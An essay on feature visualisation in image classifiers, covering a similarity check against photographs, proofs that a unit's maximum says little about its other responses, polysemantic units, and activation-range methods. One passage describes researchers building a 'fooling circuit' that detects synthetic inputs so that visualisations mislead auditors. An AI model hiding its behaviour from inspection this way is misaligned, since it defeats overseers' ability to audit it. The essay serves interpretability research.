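The experimenter chooses an output unit, because the unit's class determines which photographs should activate it. They then record the activations in every layer for photographs of that class, photographs of other classes, and the unit's visualisation.

Geirhos and colleagues compare two images at one layer using Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks all the layer's activations for each image from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings have no relationship. Because only the order counts, larger activations overall don't by themselves lower a visualisation's score.

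A raw correlation of, say, 0.14 is hard to interpret, because even photographs of unrelated things can produce similar activations. The group therefore rescales each layer's result using two comparisons between photographs:

$$S = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between the visualisation and photographs of its class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average between photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 0 means that the network processes the visualisation and photographs of its class no more similarly than it processes photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that it processes them as similarly as it processes photographs of the same class.

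Suppose that activations at one layer have an average correlation of 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.10 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.14 between the cat visualisation and cat photographs. The score is then $(0.14 - 0.10)/(0.30 - 0.10) = 0.2$, which places the visualisation a fifth of the way from an unrelated photograph to another photograph of a cat.

### What Geirhos and colleagues found on GoogLeNet

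The group ran the check in 2023 on GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with visualisations made by the 2017 Fourier method. The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third.

They acknowledge that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But the low scores extend into the middle layers of the network, where, according to Olah and colleagues, units respond to parts of objects. In those layers, the network ought to process a useful picture of a cat similarly to photographs of cats.

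The rise in similarity in the last third of the network is weaker evidence for the visualisation's faithfulness than it may seem. The search increases the activation of an output unit, which depends directly on the layers just before it, so the search has to produce some of the activations in those layers that favour the class. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in a late layer can come from different earlier units.

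The experiment used only a small sample of the possible comparisons. GoogLeNet has 138 layers and sublayers, and the largest produces 802,816 activations for each image. The group estimated that comparing every pair of photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take about 1,800 years, so they picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and calculated the rank correlation for only some of the pairs. They excluded images that the network misclassified.

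This sampling of pairs probably didn't affect the result, because cosine similarity, which is faster to calculate and was computed for every pair from the ten classes, showed the same pattern. Pearson correlation also showed it. But the published curve averages over classes and smooths over seven neighbouring layers, so "two thirds" is an approximate boundary, and some classes may have done much better than others.

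Geirhos and colleagues visualised ten output units of one network with one method, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". People who saw Fourier pictures of GoogLeNet's intermediate units did better than chance in the forced-choice task, so those pictures must have contained some information about how the units respond to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that visualisations are useful and that other networks might give different results.

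Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods, including natural exemplars. If a picture shows feathers, for example, a researcher can reasonably guess that the unit responds to feathers, but should measure the unit's activation on photographs with and without feathers before believing it. They also advise outside auditors not to rely on visualisations, because someone with access to a network can alter it to make its visualisations misleading.

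### Are the pictures just unfamiliar?

A reviewer asked whether visualisations fail only because they look unlike the images the network learned from. They do look different. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell visualisations from photographs, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly.

To answer the reviewer, they recalculated the two comparisons between photographs using less familiar collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard networks are roughly 10–15% less accurate. NINCO contains only objects that don't belong to any ImageNet class. If unfamiliarity lowered the similarity, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object should also produce rather different activations. But in both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs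 of their class, except in the last few layers.

This shows that a modest change in the type of photograph isn't enough to cause the failure. It doesn't rule out a larger effect of unfamiliarity, as the group concedes. The comparison also isn't quite right, because both NINCO images in a pair are unfamiliar in the same way, whereas the original check compares a photograph with a synthetic picture. I would instead compare photographs of cats with drawings or paintings of cats that the network classifies correctly. If those also scored near 0 in the middle layers, we could infer little about feature visualisation in particular from a low score.

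If the network processes the picture differently from photographs, the picture is a doubtful guide to photographs, even if the difference arises because the picture is unfamiliar. Someone who only wants to interpret an existing picture therefore doesn't need to know the cause, though it matters more to someone designing a better method.

### Good reasons for a low score

A visualisation might score low because it leaves out things that don't affect the unit. A picture of only feathers could explain a feather unit very well, yet it wouldn't activate the beak and sky units that photographs of birds typically activate.

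A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests how much this could matter. Suppose a layer's activations for each photograph of a class are the sum of a pattern common to the class and unrelated variation specific to that photograph. If two such photographs have an ordinary correlation of $r$, a picture that produces exactly the common pattern has a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with each photograph. If the common pattern consists of $k$ equally strong, unrelated parts and the picture produces only one, the correlation is $\sqrt{r/k}$. The table uses $r = 0.25$ and assumes that photographs of different classes are uncorrelated.

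| What the picture produces | Correlation with photographs | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole common pattern | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| One of 4 parts | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| One of 25 parts | 0.10 | 0.4 |

On these assumptions, a picture could leave out three quarters of what the class's photographs have in common and still score 1, because it also leaves out everything that differs between them. So isolating a feature doesn't by itself explain scores near 0, unless the feature is a very small part of the common pattern. But a real visualisation filled with repeated motifs also adds plenty of activity of its own, which would lower the score further.

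The check could also miss a real similarity because it compares each channel at each position, so a paw in the corner of one image doesn't match a paw in the centre of another. This affects pairs of photographs too, but photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, whereas a visualisation may spread fragments over the whole image. Averaging each channel over positions before calculating the correlation would show how much of the low score comes from layout.

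The check also gives every activation in a layer equal weight, whether or not it affects the output unit. If a few hundred activations drive the cat unit and hundreds of thousands don't, a visualisation could match photographs on all the important ones and still score close to 0. An experimenter could instead weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, as VITAL does when it makes a picture. I think this is the most important improvement to the check, because the original question was whether the picture and the photographs activate the unit in the same way, not whether they produce similar activations across the whole network.

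Scores in the early layers need particular caution. Photographs of the same class may be barely more alike there than photographs of different classes, which makes the denominator of the score very small. In another invented example, if the same-class correlation is 0.12 and the different-class correlation is 0.10, lowering a visualisation's correlation from 0.11 to 0.09 changes its score from 0.5 to −0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the two correlations differed by less than 0.01, which removes only the most extreme cases. The low scores in the middle layers are more informative if the two correlations differ more there.

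### Why a high score is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. They give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass. The network would process that picture much like the photographs, so the picture would pass the check, but a user would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

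Natural exemplars pass this check for a similar reason. The group points out that the network processes them like other natural images because they are natural images. They can still show things that don't affect the unit. Passing it therefore doesn't give a synthetic picture any advantage over a photograph.

Correlation also can't show which units cause the response. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a paper on methods that highlight the important parts of an image, tests this separately. It uses similarity measures to test whether a network's internal activations stay close to their original values, and an intervention to test whether the output depends on the same internal features.

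An experimenter could test whether a feature visualisation activates a cat unit through the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. This would involve finding the earlier units that contribute most to the cat unit's response to photographs, setting their activations to zero, and measuring how far its responses to the visualisation and to new photographs of cats fall. If both responses fall by about the same amount, both probably depend on those units. If the visualisation still activates the cat unit strongly, it must do so through other units. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units would show how much of the fall comes from damaging the network in general.

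### The check on newer methods

Geirhos and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a new visualisation method should run their check. Few papers seem to have done so. One is *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts the search from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the unit. The method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[a(\tau(x)) - \lambda \lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \rVert\right]$$

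where $x_0$ is the original photograph, $x$ the altered one, $a$ the unit's activation and $f_\ell$ the activations of a chosen earlier layer. The average is over random transformations $\tau$, such as cropping. The second term keeps the altered image's activations in that layer close to those of the original.

The paper used ordinary correlation and again found that conventional visualisations scored poorly. The accentuated photographs, which the paper calls "supernatural", correlated more strongly on average with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other. The simplified calculation above gives the same result for any image that strengthens what a class has in common and weakens what varies. Same-class similarity is therefore not really an upper limit, although Geirhos and colleagues describe it as one.

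The high scores are partly a result of the method's design, because it starts from an image that the network processes naturally and the second term penalises moving away from it. An unaltered photograph of the class would also score about 1 without explaining anything. The results for different values of $\lambda$ are more informative. With $\lambda$ at zero, the network's processing of the image became less natural and more like its processing of a conventional visualisation, despite the search starting from a photograph. This supports the suspicion that increasing a unit's activation alone tends to produce images that the network processes along different routes from photographs. A very large $\lambda$ gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, and a moderate value worked best.

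An accentuated photograph can mislead people even if the network processes it like a natural image. When the researchers accentuated the "school bus" unit in a photograph of an iguana, the image came to look much more like a bus, although the iguana had strongly inhibited that unit. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the original. The researchers therefore added a mask that hides the parts of the photograph that didn't contribute to the unit's activation.

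It also tested whether the images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw an explanation of why an unusual photograph activated a unit, then chose which of two similar photographs also activated it. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with natural exemplars and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with the reported standard errors of about five percentage points on each score. At best, images that did extremely well on the check helped people a little on a difficult task.

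VITAL presents a similar problem, because it optimises a picture's activations in earlier layers to match those of real images. The problem is only partial, because VITAL sorts the activations in each channel before matching them, which discards their positions, whereas the check compares activations position by position. A VITAL picture could therefore match its references almost perfectly and still get a modest score.

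Görgün and colleagues compared pictures and photographs of five dog breeds in the last hidden layer of a network, although their main experiments on VITAL don't include the check. They used t-SNE, which arranges items on a plane so that similar ones tend to be neighbours. The photographs formed a cluster for each breed. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the right clusters, while the Fourier pictures all landed on a single point away from the photographs. DeepInversion's pictures also fell in the right clusters, although people would struggle to see a dog in them.

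This is encouraging for VITAL, but it concerns only a late layer, and GoogLeNet's visualisations did badly in the middle layers. t-SNE also distorts distances, so a picture in the centre of a cluster isn't necessarily especially typical. An experimenter could make the test fairer by running the check on layers that VITAL didn't match. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet50 was enough for good pictures, so the blocks between them could be used for testing. The check should also use photographs that weren't among VITAL's references.

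The most relevant evidence for MACO is its plausibility score, which was better than the Fourier method's. But that score only measures distance from real images of the class, without comparing it with the distance for photographs of other classes. MACO's pictures for a cat class could be closer to photographs of cats than the Fourier pictures are, and still be no closer than a photograph of an aeroplane.

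The check needs adapting for a hidden unit, because a hidden unit has no class. An experimenter could use the unit's natural exemplars as the same-class images and random photographs as the different-class ones, and compare activations only in the layers before the unit. For a polysemantic unit, they would first need to sort the exemplars into groups. A faithful picture of a cat's face should score well against the cat exemplars but may score close to 0 against the car exemplars, so averaging over both would make the picture seem less faithful than it is.

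## What a maximum can say about the rest of a neuron's behaviour

A feature visualisation shows an input at or near a unit's maximum, but almost every photograph the network processes activates the unit less. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of function, knowing the maximum doesn't guarantee a useful prediction of the function's other values. A better search for the maximum wouldn't help, because the proofs assume that the user already has the true one.

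### The prediction problem

The theory treats a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image, written as $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The user receives

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min}, x_{\max}, f_{\min}, f_{\max})$$

which contains the inputs with the lowest and highest activation and the two activations themselves. This is generous, because publications often print only a picture of the maximum. The user then applies some rule $D$, which could be a formula or a person's judgement, to turn $\Phi(f)$ into a prediction for every other input.

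One rule works for every function. Someone who always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activation can't be wrong by more than half the range:

$$\max_x \left| f(x) - D(\Phi(f))(x) \right| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

But this rule gives the same prediction whether the picture shows a candle or a snake, so a picture is only useful if looking at it allows a better prediction than the rule does.

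The main theorem says that nothing guarantees a better one. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$, there is a function $f'$ with exactly the same visualisation, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The rule does no better on $f'$ than guessing the midpoint, however sophisticated it is, and the user can't tell from the visualisation whether the unit is $f$ or $f'$.

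A further theorem asks for much less. The user only has to say whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum, which means saying on which side of the midpoint $m$ it falls. For every rule and every $f$ that isn't constant, there is again an $f'$ with the same visualisation and at least one input $x$ where

$$\mathbf{1}[f'(x) > m] \ne \mathbf{1}[D(\Phi(f'))(x) > m]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the user puts that input on the wrong side.

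The proof needs only two functions of a single number $x$. Both are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, but one stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs steadily to 1, while the other climbs to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At $x = 0.5$ their values are 0 and 1, so any single guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. These functions reach their maximum or minimum at many inputs, but tilting the flat parts very slightly would remove the ties and hardly change the error.

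### What the user would need to know in advance

A user who already knows something about the function might do better, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis for increasingly restricted kinds of function.

| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict its values closely? | Can they tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
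| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits its training distribution as well as possible | No | No |
| It is made of affine pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes, exactly | Yes |
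| It is constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |

An *affine* function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. "No" means there is no general guarantee, though some functions in these classes are still predictable. A function is *convex* if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity rules out some possibilities, but the user can still be wrong by a quarter of the range.

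The steepness limit restricts how much activations can differ between similar images, but knowing it helps only if the limit is low enough. If the function may change twice as steeply as a straight line from its minimum to its maximum would, knowing the limit doesn't improve on the midpoint guess. Image classifiers can change their answer after imperceptible alterations to an image, so the limit for an ordinary network is probably far too high to help.

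Knowing that the network has been well trained doesn't help either, because for each of the two functions in the proof, there is a distribution of labelled data that a network would fit best by computing exactly that function.

### The lawn mower and the grass

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues argued that if an image synthesised for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. A small example, which isn't in the paper by Geirhos and colleagues, shows how much this argument can establish. Let $a$ be how clearly an image shows a lawn mower and $b$ how much grass it shows, each between 0 and 1. Consider two possible units:

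$$f_1 = 0.9a + 0.1b, \qquad f_2 = 0.1a + 0.9b$$

| Image | $a$ | $b$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn mower on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lawn mower on concrete | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Grass alone | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units have their minimum at $(0,0)$ and their maximum at $(1,1)$, and their activations are equal at each of these points. Activation maximisation would therefore return the same picture for both, a lawn mower on grass, although $f_1$ responds almost entirely to the mower and $f_2$ almost entirely to the grass. For a lawn mower on concrete, guessing an activation of 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 for both units, and any other guess is wrong by more than 0.4 for at least one of them.

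If the grass in the picture came from the search and not from the prior, the picture shows that adding grass raises the activation, but not whether grass contributes a tenth of the response or nine tenths. If we know that the unit adds up the two features in this way, we can find out by measuring its activation on a single photograph of a mower on concrete.

The example also corrects a detail in the published proof. Geirhos and colleagues say that the user can recover an affine function of two inputs exactly if its minimum is at $(0,0)$. The value there gives the constant term, but if the maximum is at $(1,1)$, the user learns only the sum of the two weights, which is 1 for both units above. Their conclusion about affine functions therefore holds in slightly more cases than they claim.

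A penalty or a fixed norm can change the result. Suppose the search is limited to values with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, much as Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall size of the image in 2009. The maximum is then at about $(0.99, 0.11)$ for $f_1$ and $(0.11, 0.99)$ for $f_2$, so the two pictures would differ and would show the right emphasis. Geirhos and colleagues also mention that regularisation might make affine functions predictable. In practice, however, penalties act on pixels rather than on amounts of mower and grass, and deep units are not affine. A learned prior could even make the two pictures look alike again, if its generator can hardly produce a mower without grass and so keeps $a$ and $b$ close together.

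### Do worst cases matter for trained networks?

The theorems prove that a misleading function exists for every rule, but not that training ever produces one. A trained network is not an arbitrary function, and perhaps training on photographs nearly always produces units whose pictures accurately reflect their behaviour.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar ones. The two functions in the proof differ by half the range on average over all values of $x$, so the counterexamples don't depend on a single odd input, and any prediction is off by at least a quarter of the range on average for one of the two. How often training produces such functions is an open question, and answering it would require a much better theory of what networks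 learn from real data.

People did better than chance in the forced-choice experiments, but this doesn't contradict the theorems, because the participants' expectations may happen to suit the units tested. Geirhos and colleagues add that an observer who does well on one function must do badly on another with the same visualisation. That is true of the set of all possible functions, but it doesn't matter in practice if networks never learn the other function.

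The theorems still show that a picture alone can't guarantee how a unit behaves elsewhere. Trusting a picture of a new unit requires other evidence, such as people accurately predicting the behaviour of many randomly chosen units in the same network from their pictures. Natural exemplars have the same problem, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently close to those peaks.

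The group also showed that a working network can contain such units, by building them deliberately. They added a *fooling circuit* to GoogLeNet that combines the activation $F$ of a unit for feathers, the activation $D$ of a unit for donuts, and the output $E$ of a small classifier that gives 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures:

$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k)$$

Here $k$ is a large constant. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and the new unit's activation is $F$. During a visualisation, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and the activation is $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. When the group made every output unit's visualisation misleading in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

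Another version needs no classifier. It adds a component that becomes active only when the activation exceeds anything photographs produce. Visualisations usually exceed that level by a wide margin. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Training is unlikely to produce either arrangement by accident, but both show that good performance on photographs does very little to constrain what a visualisation looks like.

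If the theory matters in practice, units that are closer to affine should be easier to understand from their pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had collected human answers. They started a search from each of a unit's 20 strongest natural exemplars and measured the angle between successive gradients, which is zero for an affine function because its gradient always points the same way. Units with smaller angles at the start of the search had higher human scores (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). But the correlation weakened when they included later steps, and a measure of how far the whole search strayed from a straight line showed no relationship with the scores (0.02, p = 0.86). They call this preliminary evidence, and one low p-value is weak support because they tried two measures and many path lengths.

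### Units with more than one preferred input

A picture can correctly show one thing that activates a unit and leave out others. If the unit is polysemantic, the things left out are unrelated to what the picture shows, as with the GoogLeNet channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A common explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, the theory that a network with more features than neurons stores the features as overlapping patterns across many neurons (*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, 2025). Each neuron then takes part in several patterns and responds to several features.

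Language models also have polysemantic units. *NeuronScope* (2026) studied a neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the texts that activate it form several well-separated groups with different meanings. A single description of such a neuron hides this mixture, as does a single picture of a polysemantic visual unit.

Other units respond to one kind of thing that comes in several forms. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call these *multifaceted*. Their example is the "grocery store" unit, which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shop front seen from the car park. A search can mix the colours and parts of the different forms, or it can produce one form and leave out the others. In the control with school buses, separate units for typical and varied views produced different pictures, which suggests that having several forms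 is one reason some pictures show only fragments.

It isn't always clear which of these descriptions fits a unit. A unit that responds to cats and foxes could be multifaceted, but if it also responds to cars, it is hard to find a single concept that covers all three. The practical problem for somebody using the picture is the same either way.

### Making several pictures of one unit

The simplest remedy is the term that rewards a set of images for differing. *Feature Visualization* measures the difference through textures. For each image, it calculates how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

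$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} h_i(x,y)\, h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. It writes the results for image $a$ as one long list, $g_a$, and adds this term to the objective:

$$C = - \sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

The term is lowest when all the images activate the same combinations of channels, so maximising it favours images that activate different combinations. The sum over positions discards layout, so moving an object to another corner barely increases the term.

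On GoogLeNet, the diversity term revealed four curved patterns for one channel and several kinds of ball for another. But the pictures don't separate the kinds cleanly, because the term only makes the pictures differ. It doesn't make one show a football and the next a tennis ball, for example. Extra synthetic pictures helped people only a little in the forced-choice task, and the evidence that several pictures cover what a unit responds to is mainly selected examples.

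Another approach finds the different forms among natural images and then synthesises a picture for each. For an output unit of CaffeNet, Nguyen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each image.
2. They compress each list of activations to 50 numbers and then to a position on a plane, so that images the network treats similarly usually end up close together.
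3. They divide the plane into ten clusters.
4. They average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, which gives a blurred starting image.
5. They run activation maximisation from each starting image instead of from noise.

For a hidden unit, which has no class, they start with the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activate it most.

The pictures for "bell pepper" showed red, yellow and green peppers separately, and those for "bow tie" included a tie on a white background and ties worn by people and cats. Some pictures for "grocery store" resembled rows of fruit, and the network classified two of them as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. This makes sense because some training photographs of grocery stores show little except fruit. A single picture of a shop front would not have shown this overlap between classes.

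The weakness of the method is its starting image, which is an average of real photographs. A picture that starts from blurred green peppers may stay green because the search didn't go far enough to change it. An experimenter could check this by starting the search from averages of unrelated photographs. If the "bell pepper" unit turned a green forest into green peppers and a red car into red ones, the colours in the original pictures would be weak evidence of how the unit's preferred inputs divide up. The experimenter also chooses the number of clusters in advance, so a choice of ten produces ten pictures even for a unit that responds to one thing. *Feature Visualization* reports that the approach had limited success.

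More recent methods group the inputs by how they activate the unit. *DUNE* (2026) calculates how much each unit in the layer below contributes to the chosen unit's activation on each input. It rescales each input's contributions to the same overall size, so that only their pattern matters, and clusters them. If cats and cars activate the unit through different earlier units, they should fall into different clusters. *DUNE* sets the number of clusters from the data and leaves ambiguous inputs out, whereas PURE, a 2024 method that also clusters contributions, uses a preset number and assigns every input to a cluster.

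This assumes that different concepts reach the unit by different routes. That is plausible for cats and cars, but less so for cats and foxes, which share fur, ears and eyes. Leaving out ambiguous inputs also makes the remaining clusters look cleaner, so it would help to know how many inputs a method has left out before concluding that it has found everything the unit responds to.

Once the inputs are grouped, any method that works from reference images can make a picture of each group. Görgün and colleagues show examples where VITAL makes one picture for each concept of a polysemantic unit, next to a single MACO picture of the same unit. The separate pictures are more informative, but much of the improvement may come from separating the concepts rather than from VITAL. Running MACO from a starting image for each concept would make the comparison fairer.

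### What happens below the maximum

All these remedies can still miss features that activate a unit only moderately. Borowski and colleagues mention the criticism that a feature which produces, say, 70% of a unit's maximum activation might never appear in a visualisation. Stopping the search early doesn't solve this, because it tends to give a fainter image rather than one showing a different feature.

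Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's work happens at these lower activations. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They averaged the two changes, after scaling each by its total over all photographs, and called the result $I(x)$, the unit's impact on photograph $x$. They then calculated what share of the total impact came from the photographs that activate the unit most:

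$$\text{Top impact} = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{top}} |I(x)|}{\sum_{x} |I(x)|}$$

| Most activating photographs | Share of all photographs | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
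| 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The top 100 photographs account for only about 1.5% of a unit's impact, although each matters more than seven times as much as the average photograph. The top 1,000, the number that Nguyen and colleagues clustered for hidden units of a different network, account for only about a tenth.

These figures don't prove that a picture of the maximum misses 98% of what a unit does. A unit could respond to the same feature throughout its range, only more weakly at lower activations, and the picture would then cover most of its impact. The measure also adds up absolute changes, so tiny and perhaps meaningless effects on tens of thousands of photographs can outweigh a large effect on a few.

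Some units, though, respond to different things at lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng found a unit in the last block of ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A visualisation would probably show snow, and so would the top exemplars, because the images of dog-like animals rank lower. Another unit responds to different types of bird at different activation levels. Such mixed responses may help explain why people did so badly with less extreme photographs.

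The obvious remedy is to look at photographs from the neuron's whole range of activations. *Feature Visualization* counted the ability to do this as an advantage of natural images in 2017. An experimenter can sort a large collection of photographs by activation, divide the range into intervals of equal width, and draw a few photographs at random from each. Groups with equal numbers of photographs would be a poor choice, because most of them would come from the crowded low end and the rare strong activations would share one group. Drawing at random matters because picking photographs that fit the feature visualisation would hide the mismatches that the sample is meant to reveal.

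Photographs from the middle of a neuron's activation range are often hard to interpret, since a weak activation can have many causes. Oikarinen and Weng therefore fit a weighted sum of named concepts to a unit's activations on all the photographs in a training set. They estimate how likely each concept is to be present using human labels or a model that compares images with text, and use a search to select at most ten concepts per unit. One explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To test an explanation, they have a different model estimate the concepts in new photographs, calculate the activations it predicts and compare them with the real ones. In one version of the test, which replaces the network's real activations with the predicted ones, these explanations scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

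This is better evidence about the whole range than any picture of the maximum, but it can only find concepts on the list. A feature without a name, such as a particular curve or texture, would be missing from the explanation but might be obvious in a feature visualisation.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) starts instead from a concept and measures the activations it produces. It calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's activations on inputs that contain the concept, then assigns the concept a range around $\mu$ whose width depends on $\sigma$ and a chosen factor $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ covers more of the concept's inputs but also includes more activations from other causes. The same calculation could help check a feature visualisation. If the visualisation shows snow, photographs of snow should produce activations at the top of the neuron's range, and activations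 in the rest of the range still need an explanation.

### Directions and sparse features instead of units

If superposition makes units polysemantic, visualising individual units may be a mistake. A feature would correspond to a *direction*, a particular combination of activations across a layer. One can visualise a direction $v$ by maximising $v \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the vector of the layer's activations for image $x$. *Feature Visualization* did this for random directions and found that they often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units. A useful method therefore has to find the right directions, which nobody knew how to do in 2017.

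A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and has to reconstruct every list of activations from only a few of them at a time, which encourages each direction to stand for one thing. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) takes a more direct approach for image networks by identifying a polysemantic channel and splitting it into several channels that each respond to one concept. Because the new channels are part of the network, ordinary activation maximisation works on them.

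If the split is right, each picture has only one subject to show, which deals with the problem of cats and cars. But a direction's strength is still a function of the image, computed through the same layers, so the prediction theorems apply to directions as they do to units. For example, the picture for a lawn mower direction would look the same whether the direction gave grass a weight of 0.1 or 0.9.

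Researchers working on language models still usually describe learned features by their strongest responses, which can also leave out what the features respond to at lower activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one such method, which stores a feature's 1,000 highest activations and samples 15 of them. This gives more variety than taking the top 15, but if the feature responds to something else at moderate strength, the sample may not include it.
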